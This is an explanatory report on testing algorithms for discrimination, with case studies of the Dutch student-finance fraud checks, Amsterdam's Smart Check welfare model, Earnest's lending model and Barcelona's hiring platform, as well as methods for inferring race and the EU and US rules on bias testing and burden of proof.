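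The third step also gave a different result from the one for the hiring tool. Among students classed as high-risk in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen for a check as those of Dutch origin. The formula therefore did not account for the whole disparity. Some of the remainder may reflect differences within the high-risk class, which covered scores from 60 to 180. Staff instructions probably contributed too, because they directed staff towards students living near their parents, who had already received extra points from the formula. Students with the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were visited at 8.3 times the average rate. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, though it did not investigate what had caused the disparity at this stage. It also warns that the scores used for the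 comparison were themselves biased.

There was little evidence on whether the features predicted misuse. DUO's random samples covered 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, with misuse rates of 3.6% and 3.8%. That is about 14 and 11 cases, too few to compare groups. The results of the ordinary checks are also inconclusive. In 2014, DUO found misuse in about 60% of checks on students with a non-European background and about 17% of checks on everyone else. Misuse may have been more common in the first group, but staff may also have used different grounds to select students from the two groups, and the auditors could not examine the visits themselves for bias.

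The weights had a weak basis from the start. Officials chose the features in 2010 largely from experience and common sense, and Algorithm Audit found no record of how they had put together the comparison group used to set the weights. DUO never evaluated how the algorithm was working, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

In June 2023 the government stopped using the formula and switched to random checks. This removes the proxies, but at the rates recorded for 2014, finding 1,000 cases of misuse would take about 28,000 random checks, compared with 2,600 under the old process. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, a state commission nevertheless advised the government to use random checks or check everyone, and said DUO had not sufficiently investigated alternatives to the algorithm.

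The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. In an answer published by the lower house of parliament, it said that type of education had not been a justified criterion because its link with misuse was too weak (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Distance is harder to judge because it did have some link with misuse. Larger samples could show how strong that link is, but not how much extra scrutiny of one group it would justify. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and that the government then announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

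### Earnest and the school default rate

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the cohort default rate to assess applicants. This government figure is the share of a school's former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting to repay. According to the attorney general, using the rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in both approvals and loan terms, and Earnest had failed to test its models for such disparities. The company agreed to set up fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models. Because the case settled, no court decided whether using the rate was unlawful.

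The default rate describes an applicant's former schoolmates, not the applicant. Two people with the same income, debts and repayment record can get different scores because one attended a school with a 4% default rate and the other a school with a 12% rate. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend schools with high rates, decisions that use the rate will partly reflect that difference.

The fourth and fifth steps would be the most useful here. An analyst would check whether the school's rate still predicts repayment among applicants with similar finances, and then retrain the model without it. If accuracy stayed the same, the lender would have little reason to keep the feature. If accuracy fell, the lender could show that the rate was useful, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether that justified charging borrowers for other people's defaults.

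## Testing when group membership was not recorded

Earnest agreed to test its lending models for unfair disparities, but a student lender in the United States usually has no record of its applicants' race. A paired test doesn't need that record, but selection rates, error rates and proxy analysis do. To use those methods, the tester has to ask people which group they belong to, work with somebody who already knows, or estimate it.

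### Why the information is missing

Group membership often goes unrecorded because the law forbids collecting it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains that US lenders are barred from collecting race or ethnicity from people who apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans, but mortgage lenders must collect it. The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, but also makes it harder to find out whether the lender's model puts a group at a disadvantage.

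Many people prefer not to disclose their group membership. According to Kallus and colleagues, health insurers lack this information for most of their members, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination. Companies also have reasons not to collect it. An employer that records ethnicity may be accused of using it, and one that measures a disparity creates evidence for a lawsuit.

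### Asking people

The simplest remedy is a voluntary survey. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that even US lenders may invite applicants to state their race, if the answer is used only to check compliance and cannot affect the application.

A survey can mislead if people reply after learning the result. Suppose the employer in the running example surveys its 1,000 applicants, and 80% of those it advanced reply but only 40% of those it rejected. If these reply rates are the same in both groups, the selection rates among those who reply are 67% for group A and 52% for group B. The impact ratio appears to be 0.78 but is really 0.70. The employer can correct this because it knows how many people it advanced and rejected. Counting each reply from an advanced applicant 1.25 times and each reply from a rejected one 2.5 times restores the true selection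 rates of 50% and 35%.

The correction fails if one group's rejected applicants are more reluctant to reply than the other's. If only 20% of rejected applicants in group B reply, the corrected selection rates are 43% for group A and 45% for group B, and the disparity disappears. It is therefore better to ask people when they apply, and to keep the answers away from recruiters. Some will decline, so the report will still need to give a range of ratios.

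### Totals from a statistics office or a third party

A national statistics office may already know people's sex, age and country of birth. The employer can send it a file with each applicant's identity, career-gap answer and result. The office matches the file with its own records, counts the people in each group and returns only the totals. For the hiring tool, it would need to return only eight numbers: how many people advanced and how many did not, with and without a career gap, in each group. The employer could then calculate the impact ratio and trace the disparity to career gaps without holding a record of anyone's group.

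The auditors of the Dutch student-finance checks used totals of this kind. The method can cover only what the office records. The Dutch figures on migration background went back only as far as people's parents, so they would miss discrimination against the grandchildren of immigrants.

An office may also round or withhold small counts because they can reveal a person's group, as when all three applicants in a category belong to group B. Rounding to the nearest ten would turn 7 successful applicants out of 20 into 10 out of 20, raising the apparent selection rate from 35% to 50%. The tester also has to decide in advance which features to include, because totals for career gaps cannot be used later to test the effect of postcodes.

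Where no public office can help, a trusted third party could hold the group data and run the comparison. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes this as in many cases more transparent and statistically reliable than guessing people's race. But somebody has to collect the data, and people have to trust the third party enough to provide it.

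### Inferring group from surname and address

Group inference means estimating a person's group from other data. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study racial differences in American health care. It combines two sets of census figures:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The tester calculates the right-hand side for each group, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. Suppose also that the applicant's area is home to 0.2% of all members of group B and 0.05% of all members of group A.

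- Group B: 0.30 × 0.002 = 0.00060
- Group A: 0.70 × 0.0005 = 0.00035
- Probability of group B: 0.00060 / 0.00095 = 63%

The surname alone suggested group A, but adding the address makes group B more likely because its members are four times as likely as members of group A to live in the area. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), the method gives a person named Diaz in the US postcode 90403 an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. A later version of the method also uses first names, multiplying by a third probability.

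The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a group. Xin and colleagues note that this is often false, since relatives may share a surname and live near each other. The census describes an area's residents, who may differ from those who apply for a particular job. Surnames and addresses also give little or no information about some characteristics, such as disability.

### How often the inference is wrong

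*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG is wrong about 15.1% of voters in Florida. An overall figure like this can hide much higher error rates for minorities. Xin and colleagues applied the version with first names to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their own race, and gave each voter the most probable label. Their counts imply the following rates:

| Self-reported group | Voters | Share who got the right label | Share of people with this label who belong to the group |
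|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

The labels were right for 81% of voters, but labelling everybody white would have been right for 67%. The formula labelled almost a third of Black voters white. One reason for such errors is that it is likely to label a Black person white if they have a common surname and live in a mostly white area. The underlying data are also worse for minorities, because the census often undercounts them and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

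### How cut-offs distort a disparity

These errors matter more when they are related to the decisions being tested, as they often are. Chen and colleagues studied the common practice of assigning people to a group when their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and leaving out anyone who doesn't exceed the cut-off for any group. They imagine a rich area and a poor area with 100 loan applicants each. The rich area has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor area has the reverse. A tester who knows only where people live and uses a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the rich area "A" and everyone in the poor area "B".

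The first two lending policies below are theirs, and the third is an additional example. The gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

| Who gets a loan | True gap | Gap using the cut-off | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor area | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: 70% of A and 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A and 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| In both areas: 80% of A and 20% of B | 60 | 24 | 10 |

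Under the first policy, the cut-off misclassifies 30 successful members of group B as group A and 30 unsuccessful members of group A as group B, so the gap looks far larger than it is. Under the third policy, the bank treats the groups differently within each area, so labelling people by area mixes the two groups and hides most of the difference.

The last column shows an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose. The tester counts someone in the rich area as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, instead of giving each person one label. This gives the right answer if people with the same address have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, as under the first policy. But a bank that discriminates directly treats people with the same address differently depending on their group, and the weighted method then understates the gap even more than the cut-off does.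 A small weighted gap is therefore poor evidence that a lender does not discriminate directly.

The researchers also tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. When they estimated race using only the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, the cut-off generally overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% left out 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%, and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is safer, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other.

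Inferring race can overstate one disparity and understate another in the same dataset. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. The average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using inferred race. For Asian voters, the difference from white voters fell from $2.04 to $1.77. Random mislabelling alone would have shrunk both differences, but the errors varied with the racial make-up of postcodes, which also affects premiums.

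Such errors can have serious consequences. The US government used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. More recently, Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance to insurers both include the use of inferred race as a possibility. Xin and colleagues recommend treating the results as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

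### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues show that a tester who infers group membership from surnames and addresses generally cannot determine the size of a disparity, however many people the data cover. They propose reporting every value consistent with the data. For example, suppose an area has n applicants, of whom b belong to group B and s get loans. The number of successful applicants from group B is at most the smaller of b and s, and at least b + s − n (or zero, if that is negative).

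Under the third lending policy, 62 people in the rich area and 38 in the poor area get loans. Group B could account for between 0 and 30 of the loans in the rich area and between 8 and 38 of those in the poor area. Its approval rate is therefore between 8% and 68%, and as it rises across that range, group A's falls from 92% to 32%. The gap could be anything from 84 points in favour of group A to 36 points in favour of group B. Under the first policy, the same calculation gives a gap of exactly 40 points, because everyone in an area gets the same decision.

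Ranges calculated from real data can be just as wide. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to infer race. The ranges always contained the true gap, but they also included zero. The method worked better on an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because genetic data predicted patients' race much more reliably. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose.

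A wide range shows a regulator that the evidence is weak, which a single precise estimate would hide. The tester can narrow the range by adding assumptions, such as that people with similar incomes have similar chances of a loan, but must then justify them in the report. Asking a random sample of applicants for their group would often help more, because it would also show how the inference of group membership goes wrong.

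### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

European Union data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can test for sex or age bias more easily than for racial bias. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) use specially protected data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems.

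The processing has to be exceptional and "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Six further conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
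- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias, so they can still remain unaware of it by not testing.

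Some of these conditions make testing harder. An employer that can get anonymous totals from a statistics office may be unable to show that it needs to hold the data itself. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, could keep out an independent auditor, and it is unclear from the article whether a contractor counts as another party. Deletion protects applicants but prevents anyone from repeating the test on the same records.

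The EU's data protection bodies accepted the aim but objected to the breadth of the original proposal. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they recommended allowing such processing only in narrowly defined situations where the risk of harm from bias can be shown to be serious, according to the CADE Project's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The Council and Parliament partly addressed this objection by raising the European Commission's proposed test from necessity to strict necessity, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

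Rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now remained opposed. Their joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), argues that pseudonymisation is not enough because advanced AI tools can identify people from pseudonymised data. It also argues that the rule could make the use of sensitive data routine. The groups see a gap in oversight as well, since systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the Act's other duties.

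The regulation's preamble justifies extending the permission on the grounds that detecting bias is itself a substantial public interest, and that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system or from systems outside the high-risk category. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits. This is a good reason for the extension, but it does not answer the objection about oversight, because the safeguards protect people only if somebody checks that companies follow them.

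### The end of US workforce reports

The United States, by contrast, is moving away from collecting this data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to send the EEOC a yearly form, the EEO-1. It lists the number of workers by sex and by race or ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

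The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate. She said some companies had used their figures to set diversity targets and paid managers to meet them. At the July meeting where the commission approved the proposal, she also objected that the government was making employers classify workers by race even where nobody had alleged discrimination, at a cost to them of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) summarises these arguments. In her view, the commission can still demand the data when it investigates a particular employer.

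Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that there was no evidence that the reports cause discrimination. She said they reveal patterns that individual complaints do not, and that "erasing data won't erase discrimination". Karla Gilbride, the commission's former general counsel, told NPR that the reports helped investigators decide quickly which employers to look at. This is a strong answer to the point about subpoenas, because the commission needs some reason to investigate an employer before it can demand the employer's data.

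The reports could never have shown whether a hiring tool was biased, because they cover employees and not rejected applicants. The greater risk to testing is that employers may stop asking for demographic data. New York City's bias audits use the same categories of sex, race and ethnicity as the federal reports, and the July proposal also covered some duties to keep related records. Kotagal pointed out that employers will still need the data for investigations, for their own checks and under some state laws. If some stop asking anyway, testers will have to rely more on surnames and addresses.

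## Why a system that passes its tests may still be unfair in use

Even a tester who knows which group each person belongs to can test a system only on certain people, at a certain time and by certain measures. A system that passes these tests may still treat people unfairly once officials or employers rely on it. Smart Check, a model the city of Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, is an unusually well documented example. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together, and the city gave them several versions of the model.

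### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can refer a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

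The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. They left out gender, nationality and age, avoided likely proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

The training data still had weaknesses. The labels recorded past investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

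The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, and they wanted each group to bear the same amount of it. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the assessment of fairness depended on this measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
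| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants on the city's measure. They fared 70% worse when the comparison included only people who needed no investigation, but Dutch applicants fared worse when it included only people the model had flagged.

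In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The bias against people with non-Western nationalities was even larger, so the developers reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among applications that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among the rest.

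The correction worked on the measure and the groups the developers had chosen. But the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected mathematically when base rates differ. A researcher at the city had concluded in 2020 that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* from the Dutch statistics office, CBS.

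### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the people it flagged. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction.

| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch (by 30%), non-Western (almost twice as often) | Men (by 14%) |
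| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and Pulitzer Center reports that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer needless investigations, but a low one does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause.

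Some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The difference would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the same 22% difference would be 2.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The measure also depends on the investigators' judgment. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants.

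Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists disagree with one another about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Lighthouse relied on totals that the city calculated, and any organisation that supplies the data for its own audit can influence the result.

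The accounts do agree that the city stopped because it could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

### Whether the city should have built it

Some of the people involved think the testing worked, or would have with more time. The city found the problem after 1,600 applications and at an estimated cost of €535,000, before the model was in routine use. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping returned the city to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why an AI system should have to meet a higher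 standard than the caseworkers, when nobody had systematically tried to correct their bias.

Opponents had objected long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the whole project to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, would rather see an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. He warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, in ways hard to detect. Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible in practice to develop such systems without bias or discrimination.

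Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, suggests that developers who do the work properly should succeed in some cases, but that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud (*Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, in the university magazine Cursor).

The pilot is good evidence for testing under real conditions, because the earlier tests had given no sign of the reversal. It is weaker evidence on whether more work could have fixed the model, since the city stopped before anyone knew what had gone wrong. The council's objection about proportionality would apply equally to a model with no bias.

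### When the applicants or the model change

Smart Check was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, but was then used on everyone who applied. Such a change in population can create a disparity even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who need no investigation, and 25% of those in group B. In the test sample, 50% of group A and 40% of group B need no investigation, so the model wrongly flags 10% of all the people in each group and passes on Amsterdam's measure. In real use, 93% of both groups need no investigation, so the model wrongly flags 18.6% of group A and 23.3% of group B.

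The applicant pool can also change after a system passes its tests. Suppose the employer in the running example had tested its hiring tool when only 30% of group B's applicants had a career gap. The tool would have advanced 45% of group B and 50% of group A, an impact ratio of 0.90. If redundancies at a large local firm later raised that share to 50%, the ratio would fall to 0.70 even though the software had not changed.

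Results from a hiring service in Barcelona changed substantially within a few years. Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. In 2017 the shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, and by 2022 the gap was 1.3 points. The overall shortlisting rate roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3 points. Women's relative position therefore improved too, although the data do not show why. An employer relying on the 2017 figures in 2022 would have overestimated the gap, but old figures could just as easily hide a gap that had widened.

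Developers also change models, sometimes to make them fairer. Reweighting Smart Check by nationality changed the model for every other group too, so earlier test results for those groups no longer applied. Suppliers may update their software without telling customers what has changed.

Galdón-Clavell's remedy is continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. The recommendation is sound, although Eticas, the auditing firm behind the study, could profit from providing that service. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to plan for monitoring after sale, but they can't do it alone because the employers and agencies that use the systems hold much of the necessary data.

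### What staff do with the scores

If people can overrule a model, a test of its output covers only part of the decision. In Amsterdam's pilot, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained them to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a model too readily. But staff who feel free to disagree with a model may do so more often for one group than another.

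Suppose the hiring tool ignored career gaps and recommended 44% of each group, or 264 people from group A and 176 from group B. If recruiters then overrode the tool to accept a tenth of group A's rejected applicants (34 people) and turn down a quarter of group B's recommended ones (44 people), the final selection rates would be 50% and 33%, an impact ratio of 0.66. A test of the tool's recommendations would still give a ratio of 1.00.

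The Dutch student-finance checks may be a case of this, since staff were far more likely to choose students with a non-European background even among those the formula had classed as high-risk. An organisation can check for this by recording both the system's recommendation and the final decision, then comparing how often and in which direction staff overrule the system for each group.

### Disadvantages that build up over several stages

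Selection usually takes several steps, and small disadvantages multiply. If a group advances at 90% of another group's rate in the search, the application review and the interview, each step passes the four-fifths rule. Over all three steps, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

An unfair step can also follow a fair one. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second figure may be incomplete because the agency does not systematically collect employers' final decisions. But in real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies and only 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In healthcare, shortlisting favoured women.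 Gaps in opposite directions can offset each other in the total, so a test that compared only registered candidates with hired ones would have missed both.

Galdón-Clavell found a similar contrast between types of contract. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men reached a shortlist, a ratio of 0.76, while for part-time jobs the ratio was 1.03. The study does not establish whether the platform or the staff caused these gaps, because TalentClue's supplier did not disclose how its software matches and ranks people, and the agency kept no record of the keywords and filters its staff used. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so some of the difference may have had a legitimate explanation.

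### Groups that nobody tested

Amsterdam's analysis did not check whether Smart Check treated parents differently. When Lighthouse did, it found that among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were more likely than others to be flagged. The reweighting that helped non-Western applicants had widened this gap. The developers had no reason to notice, because they had measured and corrected only the biases they were looking for.

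A group can also be missing from the data. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the agency's records contained almost none. Perhaps the service did not reach them, staff or employers filtered them out, or somebody removed their records before the audit. Comparing selection rates cannot reveal this, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. The audit found the gap by comparing the candidates' ages with official figures for the local workforce.

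Testers cannot check every possible group, and results for very small groups are uninformative. Asking the people affected can help testers choose which groups to check. The Participation Council had questioned the use of age about a year before the pilot. Complaints from real applicants may also point to groups that nobody thought of.

### Choosing which results to publish

Testing more groups, on more data and by more measures, makes harm easier to find, but it also gives an organisation more results to choose from. Lighthouse's data on Smart Check cover eight ways of dividing the applicants, three datasets and two versions of the model. With the four measures in the first table above, that allows 192 comparisons. Even if the model treated everyone alike, about ten of these would look significantly unfair by chance at the usual 5% level, and someone who wanted to attack the model could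 quote only those.

Someone defending a biased model could use chance in the same way. Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool, whose true impact ratio is 0.70, tests it at a firm with 30 applicants from group A and 20 from group B. The measured ratio will be 0.80 or higher about 36% of the time. If the supplier tests the tool at five such firms, there is about an 89% chance that at least one ratio will be that high. The supplier can then publish only that result, in a report where every number is correct.

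Selective reporting is a well-known problem in science. A researcher who measures twenty outcomes and reports only the significant one will often report a fluke, and journals that prefer striking findings make the published record even less reliable. Scientists are usually tempted to find an effect, but a company testing its own product is tempted to find none. The usual scientific safeguards protect mainly against false discoveries, and a company can get a reassuring "no significant difference" by testing too few people to detect one.

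Medical researchers reduce the problem by registering a trial's main outcome before they enrol the first patient. A fairness tester can do the same by writing down the groups, the main measure, the cut-off, the data source and the number of people before seeing any results. The plan should also include the smallest disparity that the test could reliably detect and the result that would keep the system out of use. The tester can still look further, since Lighthouse discovered the harm to parents by going beyond the city's own analysis. But the report should identify any unplanned comparisons, and the tester should repeat those with surprising results on new data.

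The organisation also has to publish every result, including those from abandoned versions and failed pilots, because a plan does little good if the organisation can still hide the outcome. Amsterdam was far more open than most, but its public record is still uneven. The city's entry for Smart Check in the national register of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. It also says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". That finding predates the pilot, and the entry gives none of the pilot's results, so someone who read only that entry would conclude that Smart Check had passed.

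## What the evidence proves in law and who can obtain it

A lawsuit can force an organisation to account for results it would rather not publish, but the person suing must first produce some evidence, and usually has far less of it than the organisation. Discrimination law therefore divides the burden of proof, the duty to convince a court of a disputed point, between the two sides. American and European law differ on how much each side must prove and on what happens when an organisation withholds its evidence.

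### Three steps under Title VII

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the steps of an American disparate-impact claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
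3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A fairness testing report mainly helps with the first step. In the running example, the selection rates of 50% and 35% are 4.7 standard errors apart, so an employer could hardly dismiss the gap as chance. But the applicant also has to connect the gap to a particular practice. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite while most of the company's other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because many innocent causes can produce an unbalanced workforce.

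A proxy analysis can supply the missing connection, for example by tracing the hiring tool's 15-point disparity to career gaps. Title VII also lets an applicant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. This may help applicants challenge a model with hundreds of overlapping features.

An employer can't excuse a disparity at one stage by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The employer then chose among those who passed, promoting 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. According to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court held that the final figures neither prevented a claim about the test nor gave the employer a defence. An employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 therefore can't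 defend the tool with a report that covers only final job offers.

The second step requires evidence about the job. The employer in the example could show that applicants with a career gap were 10 to 12.5 percentage points less likely to be qualified. At the third step, the applicant could reply that the skills test selected more qualified people with less disparity. A demographic breakdown of the training data does not belong to any particular step. It may help explain a disparity, but the legal question is how the practice affects applicants.

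Statistics can also support a claim of intentional discrimination. In *Teamsters* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that statistics combined with individual workers' experiences could be enough to require the employer to respond. A paired test is often better evidence for such a claim.

### Presumptions in European law

The EU's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on racial and ethnic equality, requires a claimant to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The other side must then prove that there was no discrimination. EU law applies the same rule to employment discrimination based on sex, age, disability, religion or sexual orientation.

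In *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*, Ringelheim (2019) explains that judges introduced this division in the late 1980s because employers usually hold the evidence. In *Danfoss*, a case about a pay system that employees could not understand, the Court of Justice held that the employer had to explain why women earned less on average. An applicant rejected by an opaque model is in much the same position as those employees.

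Statistics can raise the presumption if they are good enough. In *Enderby*, the court told national judges to check whether the figures cover enough people, reflect chance or a short-term effect, and appear significant. The hiring tool's results for 1,000 applicants would probably pass this check, but the same impact ratio from 50 applicants probably would not.

A claimant may not need statistics. Ireland's Labour Court accepted without them that a requirement to work full time puts women at a disadvantage, since making people prove the obvious would cost them money needlessly. The Irish Supreme Court later demanded statistical evidence in *Stokes*, a case about a school's admissions policy. Ringelheim considers that demand contrary to EU law. However, few people could rely on common knowledge to challenge a model, because the effect of its features is rarely obvious.

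General research can also count as evidence when it fits the facts of a case. France's highest civil court held that studies of ethnic profiling by police, combined with witness reports, could shift the burden of proof to the state.

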